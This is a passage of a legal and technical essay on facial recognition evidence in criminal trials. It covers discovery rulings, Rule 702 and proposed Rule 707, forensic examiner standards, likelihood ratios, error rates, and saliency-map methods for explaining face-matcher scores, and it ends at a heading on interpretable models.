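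- **Pointing to someone else.** The search returned other people, some of whom ranked above Miles on one of the lists.

None of these uses depends on the State presenting the match at trial. The defense side won on that point, with less opposition than one might expect. The state's attorney general had already conceded that disclosing the probe, the matches and the context of a search was prudent, and the police chiefs' association had accepted that defendants could obtain information about how police used the software. Knapp (2026), in *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use*, reports that civil liberties advocates praised the ruling as a major step toward transparency.

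But the court reversed the part of the order that covered source code and other proprietary information, because the trial judge had skipped both steps of the *Pickett* test. Miles also had no equivalent of Riley's declaration about the software in his own case, and his lawyer told the justices, "I don't know how helpful it will be in my case." The reversal was without prejudice, so Miles can ask again if he can show a particularized need.

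### The request for facial measurements

Item 3 on the list comes closest to a request for a saliency map. The defense wanted a list of the measurements, "nodal points" or other marks that the system uses to create its description of a face, and the weight of each. Although such a list would describe the system in general and a saliency map concerns one comparison, both are meant to show which parts of a face affect the matcher's result.

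Outside the full list, item 3 is the only request that Fasciale neither mentions by number nor clearly describes. He names items 1, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 13 as straightforward things that the State should produce, and notes that it has already produced parts of items 8 and 10. His descriptions of the two categories also cover error rates (item 4), the original probe (item 6) and the database (item 11). He treats the source code (item 2) as proprietary.

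Fasciale did not name item 3 as something the State must plainly hand over, but he did not rule that defendants can never have it. The omission is weak evidence that he meant to exclude it, because he wrote that his examples of tools and materials were not a complete list, and his numbering may contain a slip. He puts item 5, the NIST results, among the records of how police used the search, just after mentioning the original probe, which is item 6.

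The outcome of the request probably depends on whether the information is proprietary. If it isn't, Miles can argue that it helps identify the tool and belongs in the same category as the software's name and error rates. If the State shows that it is, Miles has to establish a particularized need for it, as he would for the source code. No judge in the case has decided whether the information is proprietary. The decision also does not settle whether defendants have a right to a saliency map, because a map was not among the thirteen items.

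A more basic problem with item 3 is that a modern matcher has no such list. Lerer explains that older systems measured the distances between facial features, while newer ones use deep neural networks, so the request fits the older kind. Mawla's opinion in *Arteaga* also describes the technology in those older terms, as software that measures the "peaks and valleys" of a face, and cites a 2013 law review note.

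A deep network starts with pixel values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, combines the results and passes them to the next layer. After many layers, the output is the embedding, and any number in it may depend on pixels from all over the face.

It is still possible to calculate how much each number in the embedding adds to a similarity score. With cosine similarity, position *i* contributes

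aᵢbᵢ / (|a| |b|),

and the contributions add up to the score. For an embedding of 512 numbers, the defense would receive 512 contributions without labels. There is also no fixed label to find. Suppose the developer rotated every embedding in the system in the same way, which mathematicians write as multiplying by a rotation matrix Q. The individual numbers would change, but the lengths of the lists would not, and

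(Qa) · (Qb) = a · b.

Every score and candidate list would stay the same, so the score does not depend on any particular position representing the nose, the eyes or anything else.

The list requested in item 3 might therefore not exist. The nearest alternative would be the network's learned weights, often millions of numbers that nobody can read as facial measurements. A vendor would very likely call those a trade secret, so the request would again be subject to the *Pickett* test.

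The source code alone would not solve the problem either. In *Pickett*, Fasciale worried about bugs in human-written instructions. A face matcher can have those too, but much of its behavior comes from its learned weights. Riley's request for information about the model and its training data was better suited to the problem.

Lerer makes a better version of item 3 elsewhere in her brief, where she asks why the software ranked Miles above other strong candidates and whether a shadow or blemish in the photo artificially raised his score. These questions make sense for a deep network, and saliency maps are meant to answer questions of this kind. They also concern the search in this case, so they give a lawyer a better chance of showing a particularized need than a general request for measurements would.

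### When the State has no records

Arteaga won the right to the records but never received them. Prosecutors did not appeal, but they said they could not supply the details, largely because police in another state had made the match. According to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use*, he had by then spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He denied the robbery and said he had been visiting relatives in New York State that day, but the family friend who could have confirmed it had died of COVID-19. He pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children, and no court ever tested the search. Lerer describes the sentence as almost equal to the time Arteaga had already served.

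The ruling may have helped others. Arteaga told the New Jersey Monitor that a stranger in a courthouse holding cell had hugged him and said, "Because of your case, I'm going home!" But Lerer said in the same article that prosecutors were still failing to provide the information and were telling defense lawyers to subpoena it themselves. Some vendors also require police to sign nondisclosure agreements.

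The same problem could arise in *Miles*. Silberman (2025) writes in *Brief on Behalf of Tybear Miles* that the State asked the New York and New Jersey face recognition unit for its records and learned that there was "no file". The New Jersey State Police found no record of a request either, so it is unclear who produced the four pages that the defense received. Silberman, who represents Miles, accuses the State of appealing to escape the consequences of records that never existed or that someone destroyed. He has not proved that, but a right to records does little for defendants if agencies don't keep them. Lawmakers could require agencies to keep records, but Janoski (2026) reports in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* that the sponsors of New Jersey legislation first want to understand how police use the technology.

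If the State can't produce the records in *Miles*, the trial judge will decide what to do. According to Lerer, the judge could tell jurors that they may assume the missing records would have hurt the State, exclude evidence closely tied to the search or, in an extreme case, dismiss the charges.

A military judge dismissed *Delisfort*, the case that the prosecutors in *Miles* had tried to distinguish from their own. Nandagopalan and colleagues report that the Army Court of Criminal Appeals upheld the dismissal in May 2025 because the government had disclosed information about its face search too late. The trial judge had found that the delay hurt the defence, which had to reveal its trial strategy to explain why it needed the records.

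## The view that reliability is shown by tested error rates

Many forensic scientists would start with the error rates that the court in *Miles* ordered the State to disclose. They think a method belongs in court if it gives right answers in tests that resemble the case, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. Barack Obama's President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology argued this in 2016 about methods such as fingerprint comparison. It wanted studies that treat the examiner as a black box, in which researchers hand out pairs of prints whose true origin they know and count the wrong answers. The council would not accept an examiner's experience or confidence as a substitute for that count.

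The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ask whether you would rather fly in an untested plane with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or in a well-maintained one that has completed 100 safe flights but comes with no explanation. The legal scholars Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney quote the question in an article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, excerpted for its members. Most people would choose the second plane, but 100 safe flights don't rule out a high crash rate. A plane with a 3 percent chance of crashing on each flight would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 in a row. Anyone who relies on testing needs to know how much was done and under what conditions.

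### *Frye*, *Daubert* and Rule 702

American courts use two main tests for scientific evidence. The older one, which some states still use, comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court refused to admit evidence from an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a judge asks whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique.

The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Federal judges now have to assess reliability themselves, and the Court suggested five things to consider: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 turns this into conditions for expert testimony. The side that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony

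- will help the jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The last condition is probably the hardest for a face match to meet, because a matcher that is very accurate on passport photos can still be unreliable on a face 43 pixels wide.

Neither *Daubert* nor Rule 702 expressly requires a method to be explainable, and scholars disagree about what this means for neural networks. Feigenson and Carney would admit expert testimony based on a black-box system if independent tests showed that the system's results were accurate and consistent. They write about generative AI and count facial recognition among its forensic uses. They concede that tests good enough for *Daubert* do not yet seem to exist. One reason is that companies do not let outsiders test some models.

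Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, whose article the committee also excerpted, think *Daubert* forbids relying on error rates alone, because a judge has to assess the method as well as the result. A judge who hears that a network found a "match" cannot tell how it got there. They describe a system that learned to recognize horses from a copyright tag in the corner of the horse pictures. It would do well in any test whose horse pictures carried the tag, and badly elsewhere. This is a strong argument against careless testing, but a test on pictures without the tag would also have exposed the problem. To know to run that test, someone would first have had to suspect the tag, and an explanation can prompt that suspicion.

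Some judges already ask for explanations. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court in Delaware rejected an expert's estimate of patent damages partly because he could not explain how a commercial tool calculated its scores. Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, approved of the decision but wrote that an expert has to be able to explain why the AI is reliable, which is a slightly different requirement. An expert could meet it with good test results, without knowing what happens inside the network.

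### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to experts, and not everyone who presents a machine's output is one. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, gives face recognition as an example. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, imagines a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. It is unclear whether Rule 702 covers that testimony. The rule against hearsay probably doesn't, because it exists to let lawyers cross-examine whoever made a statement, and nobody can cross-examine software. (The law professor Jeffrey Bellin wants to extend the hearsay rule to AI anyway. His abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.)

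The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to close the gap with a proposed Rule 707. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended the rule for public comment, and the judiciary published it that August. The first version covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. A court could admit such evidence only if it met the four conditions of Rule 702. The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

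Capra's memorandum counts 59 comments on the rule. Three supported it as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" could cover almost anything, and some misread the rule as an easier way to get AI evidence admitted. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*. The ACLU supported the rule but wanted it to require an expert every time. It told the committee that prosecutors often present the output of an investigative tool through officers who know only that they used it as trained. The ACLU argued that a vendor's documents don't fix this, because nobody can cross-examine a document and the vendor wants to keep its police customers.

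On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It settled on a new draft for further study, and Furman's report presented that draft to the judiciary's Standing Committee for its June meeting. The draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated and requires notice to the other side. Under the draft, the party offering the evidence will ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but a court may accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances."

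According to the draft's official commentary, if nobody can explain how an AI process reached its result, a court should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. But an expert may overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and pointing, for example, to validation studies that found a low error rate. The draft therefore makes explanation the default and accepts validation as a substitute. Nobody can fully explain a modern facial recognition system, so a prosecutor with a face match would need to rely on validation nearly every time.

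The commentary also tells judges to ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone validated the system in conditions sufficiently similar to the case, and whether independent evaluators could use it. None of this requires reasons for an individual score, which a saliency map is supposed to provide. The closest passage is about whether the opponent learned enough about "how and why the process works", including what a human expert would have had to disclose. Human experts in federal criminal cases generally have to disclose the reasons for their opinions. A defense lawyer could therefore argue that the passage covers the reasons for a particular match, though the argument would be new and the draft may never become law.

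The committee planned to consult technical experts in the fall. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice, an October symposium would consider whether the rule was necessary. Lexvisio gives the date as October 15, 2026, but no report of a decision had surfaced by early December. Even if the committee goes ahead, the earliest possible date for the rule is more than three years after May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

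Rule 707 would not have helped Miles or Tolbert even if their state courts had adopted it, because it governs evidence at trial, and prosecutors in both cases said they would keep the match from the jury.

### What standards ask of a facial examiner

A human examiner can present a facial comparison to a jury, and several bodies have written standards for that work. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), a group of practitioners, publishes a list of facial features to compare, which ASTM International, a standards organization, issues as a formal standard. NIST's Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC) reviews and promotes forensic standards in the United States. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) has its own manual for facial comparison.

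These bodies favor morphological comparison, the feature-by-feature method that Coulson used in the Williams search. *3D Face Reconstruction* (La Cava, Orrù and colleagues, 2023), a survey of computer methods for forensic work, explains why the alternatives are worse. Judging a face as a whole is very inaccurate when the examiner doesn't know the person. Measurements between points on the face vary with where the examiner puts the points, the camera angle and the person's expression. Laying one photo over another is unreliable unless the two were taken under similar conditions.

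A full examination has four stages. First, the examiner studies the images and notes which features are clear enough to use. Second, the examiner compares features such as the hairline, eyes, nose, ears and scars, and writes down the similarities and differences. Third, the examiner weighs these findings and considers whether lighting, angle or age could explain any difference. Finally, a second examiner checks the work. FISWG distinguishes this process from the quicker reviews that produce investigative leads, so it would be unfair to hold the Williams search to every part of it. But a check that took four minutes and did not include the first examiner's notes would be poor under almost any standard.

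Examiners must also limit what they conclude, because no one has good statistics on how common most facial features are. In *R v Atkins* (2009), England's Court of Appeal let an expert use a verbal scale to say how strongly the comparison supported an identification, as long as the jury understood that the scale was not based on a statistical database. Since October 2023, the UK Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code has required forensic providers to show that a method is fit for its specific purpose. Courts may consider a failure to follow the code.

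A saliency map and the examiner's record both point to regions of the face, but the record contains much more. "Scar above the left eyebrow, visible in both images" is a claim about a named feature that another person can check. A red patch above the left eyebrow on a saliency map could mean a scar, a shadow or the edge of a cap. The map also does not show how many other people share the feature.

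A lawyer can ask an examiner why they dismissed a difference, and a laboratory can give the examiner test cases to see how often they are wrong. The record makes the questioning more effective. King could challenge Coulson's testimony about the ears because her notes from the search contradicted it. Nobody can question a saliency map this way. An expert can testify about the map, but did not make the comparison and may know no better than the lawyer why the matcher gave a region more weight.

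Matchers are easier to test than human examiners because software can compare millions of pairs, far more than any examiner, and the same version should give the same score for the same two images. The defense can use this advantage only if it has access to the system. La Cava and colleagues report that Italian police have used a face search system called SARI since 2017 to find candidates, whom specialists then examine. As of 2023, its results could not serve as evidence in criminal cases because the defense could not access the system and repeat the search.

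### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists increasingly prefer a number to a verbal scale. The usual choice is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a finding is under two explanations. For a similarity score, it is

LR = P(score | same person) / P(score | different people).

Take an invented example. Researchers collect many pairs of images that resemble the pair in the case and run them through the same matcher. About 4 percent of the same-person pairs score close to 0.5, as do 0.01 percent of the different-person pairs. A score of 0.5 then has a likelihood ratio of

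0.04 / 0.0001 = 400.

The score is 400 times as likely if the images show one person as it is if they show two. That does not make it 400 times as likely that they show one person. For that, a court has to start from the odds before the comparison:

odds after = LR × odds before.

If police found the suspect by searching ten million people, one of whom is the culprit, and had no other evidence, the odds of guilt before the match were 1 to 9,999,999. This score raises them to about 1 to 25,000, so the suspect is almost certainly innocent. But if phone records had already narrowed the field to 20 people, the odds of guilt would start at 1 to 19 and rise to about 21 to 1. The score is the same in both cases. The phone records can make this difference because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like. A lineup choice based on the same resemblance would add much less.

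Calibration is the step that converts scores into ratios. One common method fits the formula

log LR = α + β × score

to pairs for which researchers know the truth, then checks it on new pairs. If the calibration is good, ratios near 400 will be about 400 times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. The values of α and β hold only for one matcher and one kind of image. With blurrier images, a score of 0.5 might turn up in 5 percent of same-person pairs and 1 percent of different-person pairs, and the ratio would fall from 400 to 5.

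A jury would learn far more from a calibrated ratio than from Michigan's score out of 1,000, and more than from a heat map. The ratio would also be easy to abuse. A prosecutor who told jurors "400 to 1" without mentioning the ten million faces would mislead them badly.

### Good results on good photos

NIST runs the best-known public tests of one-to-many searches and measures accuracy in two ways. In the first, the matcher always returns a ranked list, and NIST counts how often the right person is not ranked first. In the second, NIST sets a minimum score, typically high enough that only 0.3 percent of searches for people outside the gallery return anyone, and counts how often the matcher misses people who are in the gallery. Michigan's search had no minimum score, so a low false positive rate from the second kind of test does not apply to it.

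The best matchers make very few errors on good photos. In 2018 the most accurate one failed in only 0.2 percent of searches of a database of 26.6 million photos, compared with 4 percent for the best one in 2014. Matchers have improved since then. But error rates depend heavily on image quality. In NIST tests from around the same time, one leading matcher's error rate rose from 0.1 percent on high-quality mugshots to 9.3 percent on photos taken in everyday settings. Newer matchers would do better on those photos too, but a tiny, poorly lit face under a baseball cap is harder still to match.

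La Cava and colleagues argue that test results in general support a system only for the use for which it was tested. A system built for sharp frontal photos can pass its tests and still perform badly on surveillance video. Prosecutors who cite NIST's best figures in a case with a poor probe image are therefore using the wrong evidence, even by the standard of the people who trust testing most.

A laboratory could run the right test, but a small one would not be enough. Suppose a matcher makes no false matches in 300 independent comparisons of different people in poor surveillance images. Its true false match rate could still be as high as 1 percent, since a matcher with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of making no false matches in the test (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, searching a gallery of ten million would produce about 100,000 false matches. Researchers can get more comparisons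 by pairing everyone in a test set with everyone else, which gives nearly 500,000 pairs from 1,000 people. But because each face appears in many pairs, these provide less information than 500,000 independent pairs.

### What an average says about one defendant

Suppose the State has done all this and reports a false match rate of one in a million on images like the probe. The defendant can still object that the figure is an average and that the trial concerns a single match.

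The objection has some force. Suppose 90 percent of the test comparisons involve people for whom the false match rate is 1 in 10 million, and the other 10 percent involve people for whom it is 91 in 10 million. The average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10 in 10 million,

or one in a million. For a defendant in the smaller group, the real rate is about nine times the one the jury hears. The gap between the two groups in this example is well within the range that King reported from NIST's tests.

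Supporters of testing can answer that the State should then report the rate for the defendant's group, and for similar lighting, angle and resolution. This is a good answer up to a point, though each extra condition makes the test more relevant but leaves fewer images to run it on, until only the probe image is left. A court eventually has to accept a rate from cases that are merely similar, as courts do with every forensic method, including DNA.

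Interpreting an explanation of an individual match also requires error rates. Suppose a saliency map shows that the score depended mostly on the brim of a cap. The matcher may rely on the brim in many correct matches too, so nobody can treat the map as strong evidence of a mistake without testing a large number of such matches to find out how often they are wrong.

A saliency map could still help a lawyer choose what to test. The average error rate doesn't show which of many possible subgroups to ask about. If the map is accurate and highlights a person's cap, the lawyer can ask how often the matcher is wrong about people in caps.

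## The view that saliency maps can give grounds for challenge

The best argument for saliency maps is that they describe the one comparison a defendant has to contest, whereas an error rate describes thousands. If a map shows that the score depended heavily on a pair of glasses, a shadow or the background, the defense lawyer can challenge that match without having to persuade a judge that face recognition is unreliable in general. For example, the lawyer can say that the software matched two pairs of glasses, and ask the State to run the comparison again with the glasses covered, which software can do in seconds.

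Few researchers who make these maps seem to have had defendants in mind. *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a traveler whom an automatic border gate fails to match with their own passport. Williford, May and Byrne (2020) come closer to police work in *Explainable Face Recognition*. They start from the candidate list an examiner receives, and ask why the matcher returned those faces and whether it used the features that FISWG's standards tell examiners to compare. They wanted to expose bias, but they also hoped to increase examiners' confidence in matchers, and a persuasive map could increase that confidence even when the match is false.

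The clearest legal claim comes from Mirabet-Herranz, Winter and colleagues in *XAIface*, a European project whose members included legal scholars in Vienna. They cite a 2023 opinion in which an adviser to the EU's top court called for explanations that help people challenge automated decisions. They write that saliency maps "may be one way to satisfy" this, because colors can show which factors mattered and how much. They concede that the court's judgment did not explicitly discuss the point. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey, concludes however that maps often highlight important regions but fall short of a full account that a forensic analyst could follow.

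### A score for two pictures

Engineers first developed saliency maps for classifiers, which sort pictures into categories fixed in training, such as "bird" or "elephant". Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, marks the parts of a picture that raised the score for one category. A matcher only scores pairs of pictures. It has no category for Robert Williams, and its developers probably never trained it on a photo of him.

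How much a region of a face matters depends on the face it is compared with. Thick black glasses in a probe image may raise the similarity score against a man in similar glasses and lower it against a man without any. *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023) criticizes earlier work that mapped each face on its own, because the parts that make a face distinctive need not be the parts that resemble the other face. Its method produces two maps for each picture in the pair, one of the regions that raise the score and one of the regions that lower it.

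Grad-CAM can also highlight the wrong part of a face. It takes a coarse grid of values from late in the network and enlarges it to the size of the photo, assuming that each cell reflects the part of the photo beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested this assumption on face recognition networks. In the deeper networks, cells at the top of the grid drew on the center of the face.

### Covering parts of the face

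The simplest way to find out whether a region matters is to cover it and see what happens to the score. Masking methods do this hundreds or thousands of times. They need only a way to submit pictures and read the scores, so they work without access to the inside of the matcher.

Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, describe a basic version called S-RISE. The software makes 1,000 random masks and applies each one to the probe. It submits the masked probe together with the untouched gallery photo and records the score. Then it adds up the masks, weighting each one by its score:

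H = s₁M₁ + s₂M₂ + … + s_N M_N.

Each mask M has high values where the picture shows through and low values where it doesn't. A pixel gets a high total if the scores tended to be high when it was visible. The software then repeats the process with masks on the gallery photo. It masks only one photo at a time because a matcher can wrongly match two masked faces.

CorrRISE, the method that Lu and colleagues introduced, replaces the weighted sum with a correlation. By default, the 2024 version uses 1,000 masks for each pair, each with ten black squares. The squares are 30 pixels wide and the picture is 112, so one mask can hide up to 72 percent of the face. For each pixel, the software lists whether each mask left it visible (m = 1) or hid it (m = 0), and computes the Pearson correlation between that list and the scores:

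r = Σ(mₖ − m̄)(sₖ − s̄) / √[Σ(mₖ − m̄)² × Σ(sₖ − s̄)²],

where m̄ and s̄ are averages. The result lies between −1 and 1. Pixels with a positive correlation go into the similarity map, and those with a negative one go into the dissimilarity map.

The size of the squares limits the map's detail. A single mole that affected the score would show up as a broad patch of color, because any square that hides the mole also hides much of the skin around it.

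### A map worked out by hand

Suppose a probe shows a thief in thick black glasses, and the gallery photo shows a suspect in a similar pair. The matcher gives the two photos a score of 0.50, which is above the threshold of 0.40, so it reports a match. An expert divides the probe into four regions and tries eight masks, the first of which hides nothing.

| Mask | Forehead | Glasses | Nose | Mouth | Score |
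|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | visible | visible | visible | visible | 0.50 |
| 2 | visible | visible | hidden | hidden | 0.45 |
| 3 | visible | hidden | visible | hidden | 0.25 |
| 4 | visible | hidden | hidden | visible | 0.10 |
| 5 | hidden | visible | visible | hidden | 0.50 |
| 6 | hidden | visible | hidden | visible | 0.35 |
| 7 | hidden | hidden | visible | visible | 0.15 |
| 8 | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.10 |

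For the weighted sum, the expert adds up the scores of the masks that leave a region visible. The glasses get

0.50 + 0.45 + 0.50 + 0.35 = 1.80.

For the correlation, the average score is 0.30, and each region is visible in half the masks. The top of the fraction for the glasses comes to 0.60 and the bottom to √(2 × 0.21), or about 0.65, which gives a correlation of 0.93. The same steps for the other regions complete the map:

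| Region | Weighted sum | Average score when visible | Average score when hidden | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 1.30 | 0.325 | 0.275 | +0.05 | 0.15 |
| Glasses | 1.80 | 0.45 | 0.15 | +0.30 | 0.93 |
| Nose | 1.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | +0.10 | 0.31 |
| Mouth | 1.10 | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Both methods rank the glasses highest, but they differ on the mouth, which lowers the score slightly. The mouth's correlation is negative, so CorrRISE would color it as dissimilar. Its weighted sum is positive, like those of all the other regions, so a reader would have to know that a region with no effect gets 1.20 (half the total of the scores) to see that the mouth counts against the match.

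### What the map asserts

In the experiment with this matcher, these two photos and these eight masks, the score was 0.30 higher on average when the glasses were visible. Another expert with the same software could check that result. It does not mean that the thief and the suspect are different people, since the same man could have worn the same glasses in both photos.

The most useful number for a lawyer is the difference in score, which a heat map based on correlations doesn't show. If all eight scores had been ten times closer to their average, the correlations and the map would be the same, but the glasses would change the score by only 0.03. The lawyer should therefore ask for the scores as well as the map.

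None of the eight masks covered only the glasses. I built the example so that the regions' effects are additive, which means covering the glasses alone would lower the score to 0.20, well below the threshold.

 Real matchers need not behave so neatly, so an expert should run that comparison directly.

A mask that hides the glasses also hides the eyes behind them, so a prosecutor could answer that the matcher had compared the eyes. This map couldn't settle the dispute, and the expert would need to edit out the frames or find a photo of the suspect without them.

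The way the software hides a region also affects the result. Williford and colleagues got better results in their tests by blurring a region than by painting it gray. Zhang and Günther warn that black squares add sharp edges that a network may respond to, and that blurring may remove little information because modern networks cope well with blurred pictures. An expert who reports that hiding the glasses lowered the score should also say how the software hid them.

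### Tracing the score back through the network

A network is a very long formula, so software can also calculate how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. This is called the gradient, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Unlike masking, this calculation requires the network's learned weights.

Huber and colleagues call their gradient method xSSAB. It starts with the products aₖbₖ, which add up to the score if both embeddings have length 1. For a threshold t and an embedding of N numbers, a product counts for a match if it is at least t/N and against one if it is smaller. With a threshold of 0.40 and 512 numbers, the cutoff is about 0.0008. The software traces each group back to the pixels separately to make a map, subtracts the second map from the first and blurs the result.

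According to Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, gradients of the final score can fluctuate sharply and produce noisy maps. Their alternative, FGGB, makes a separate gradient map Gₖ for each number in the probe's embedding, scales all the maps to the same overall strength and combines them:

S = Σ Gₖ × (wₖ − t/N),

where wₖ is the amount that position k adds to the score. Positive values of S form the similarity map and negative values the dissimilarity map.

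Both methods depend on the individual numbers in the embedding, which a rotation can change without affecting any score. For example, multiplying the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) position by position gives 0.6 and 0, which add up to a score of 0.6. If both embeddings are rotated by 45 degrees, the products become about −0.1 and 0.7. The score is still 0.6, but with a threshold of 0.40, the support for a match has moved from the first position to the second. Two matchers with identical scores could therefore produce different gradient maps. Masking methods avoid this problem because they use only the scores.

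FAME, the newest of these methods, changes the picture in many small steps. Zhang and Günther adapted it from a technique for fooling neural networks. At each step, the software computes the gradient g of the score and alters the probe x to lower the score:

x ← x − η × g / max|g|.

The step size η is 1/255, one level of brightness in an ordinary digital image. After 500 steps, the software marks the pixels that have changed the most and blurs the result. To find dissimilar regions, it changes the picture to raise the score rather than lower it. FAME needs no match threshold, but it identifies the pixels that the software altered most to lower the score, which is harder to explain to a jury than a masking method that covers up a pair of glasses.

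Researchers have timed several of these methods on different equipment, so only times from the same source are comparable. The table includes xFace, an earlier masking method that covers the face systematically instead of at random.

| Method | Work for one pair | Time per pair | Timed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| xFace | 2,260 forward passes | about 12 seconds | Huber and colleagues |
| xSSAB | one forward and one backward pass per image | 0.24 seconds | Huber and colleagues |
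| CorrRISE | 500 masks, applied to each image | 10.6 seconds | Zhang and Günther |
| FGGB | one backward pass per number in the embedding | 13.7 seconds | Zhang and Günther |
| FAME | 500 steps | 3.0 seconds | Zhang and Günther |

These differences matter at a border gate but hardly at all in a criminal case. At the speed in the table, CorrRISE could map all 486 images returned by the Shinola search in about an hour and a half, far less time than it would take to get access to the matcher.

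### Why this person and not another

Maps for pairs of faces tend to highlight the eyes and nose almost every time. Williford and colleagues thought this was too little to explain why a matcher preferred one candidate to a similar one, so they used three pictures. Besides the probe, there is a "mate", who is supposed to be the same person, and a "nonmate", who is someone else. With p, m and n as the three embeddings, they define a loss:

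L = max(0, |p − m|² − |p − n|² + α).

The loss is zero when the probe is closer to the mate than to the nonmate by at least the margin α, and it grows as that difference in distance falls below α. One of their methods finds the network units that most affect this loss and traces each back to the picture. The other, called DISE, covers two small areas of the probe at a time, mostly around the eyes and nose, and gives more weight to masks that reduce the difference in distance.

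Lu and Ebrahimi object that a matcher scores each pair of pictures separately and never compares three, and that the regions most similar to the mate need not be the ones least similar to the nonmate. They are right about the matcher, and a map for one pair is better if the dispute is about why a score passed the threshold. But an examiner with a candidate list has to choose among people, and the three-picture method fits that choice better. Coulson picked Williams, the ninth face on Rank One's list. A three-picture map could show which parts of the probe were more similar to Williams and which were more similar to the man ranked first.

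Calling the defendant the "mate" presupposes that the defendant is the person in the image, which is for the jury to decide. A fair expert would run the method both ways, with the defendant as the mate and then as the nonmate. The expert should also disclose how they chose the other person, because Williford and colleagues found that a different nonmate can produce a different map, although the maps became more consistent with a large set of nonmates.

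In 2024 Lu and colleagues extended CorrRISE to one-to-many searches more simply, by repeating the pair method for the probe and each of the top-ranked faces. In one of their examples, the map for the first face showed strong similarity to the probe, while the maps for the fourth and fifth highlighted the glasses. A defendant ranked fourth could use such a map to argue that the software may have relied on the glasses.

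The same method can examine a photo that the search failed to return, such as Williams's current license photo. His lawyers would want a dissimilarity map to find out what kept the score down. Masking is less accurate here, because covering part of a face has little effect on a score that is already low. Lu and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which the software builds a second picture from the gallery face but keeps the probe's pixels inside the masked squares. If this picture scores well below 1 against the gallery face, the pixels in those squares probably differ. Zhang and Günther doubt that dissimilarity maps always make sense, because it is hard to say which parts of two different faces should differ most.

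### Challenges that a good map could support

Saliency maps may be most useful when the probe photo has been edited. Michigan's examiners sometimes mirrored half a face, and New York police have pasted in other people's features. If much of a map's color falls on an invented part of the face, the lawyer can ask for a new search with the original photo. A list of edits would also reveal the change, but the map could indicate how much it affected the match.

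An experiment by Huber and colleagues shows how large the effect of such edits can be. They took pairs of photos of different people and pasted 27 small patches from one photo onto the other. The false match rates of four matchers rose from between 0.2 and 0.5 percent on the unedited photos to between 43 and 66 percent on the edited ones. The maps located the patches better than random guessing did. This was an extreme test, because the patches came from the same face that the matcher was comparing with the edited photo. A detective who pastes in a stranger's mouth would be more likely to steer the search toward people who resemble the stranger.

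If the probe shows glasses or another accessory, the lawyer could instead ask the State to cover it, search the gallery again and report whether the defendant is still on the list. If he drops off while other candidates remain, the lawyer has a concrete reason to question why police pursued him.

The evidence for hats and backgrounds is weaker. In Lu and colleagues' examples, hats and backgrounds usually lower the score, which makes sense because the other photo seldom contains the same hat. Lu and colleagues also show two false matches between people who look very much alike. The maps for these matches highlight the nose and mouth and show no significant dissimilar region. A map like that would give a defendant little basis for a challenge, and a prosecutor might want to show it to the jury.

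A map could still help if the defendant has a visible feature that the culprit lacks. Williford and colleagues saw no sign in their maps that the matchers they studied used scars, moles or other small marks, which human examiners look for. Suppose the defendant has a scar on his cheek and the man in a clear probe photo does not. A jury can see the difference without software, but may assume that the matcher took it into account and found a match anyway. If covering the scar barely changes the score, the defense can answer that the matcher gave the scar almost no weight.

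## The view that the matcher itself must be interpretable

A saliency map is an after-the-fact attempt to explain what an opaque matcher did. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, argue that such explanations aren't good enough when someone could go to prison. Brandon Garrett is a law professor at Duke University, and Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist there who builds interpretable models. They think police and prosecutors should have to use such models unless the government can show something like a compelling reason not to.

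### The case for a glass box

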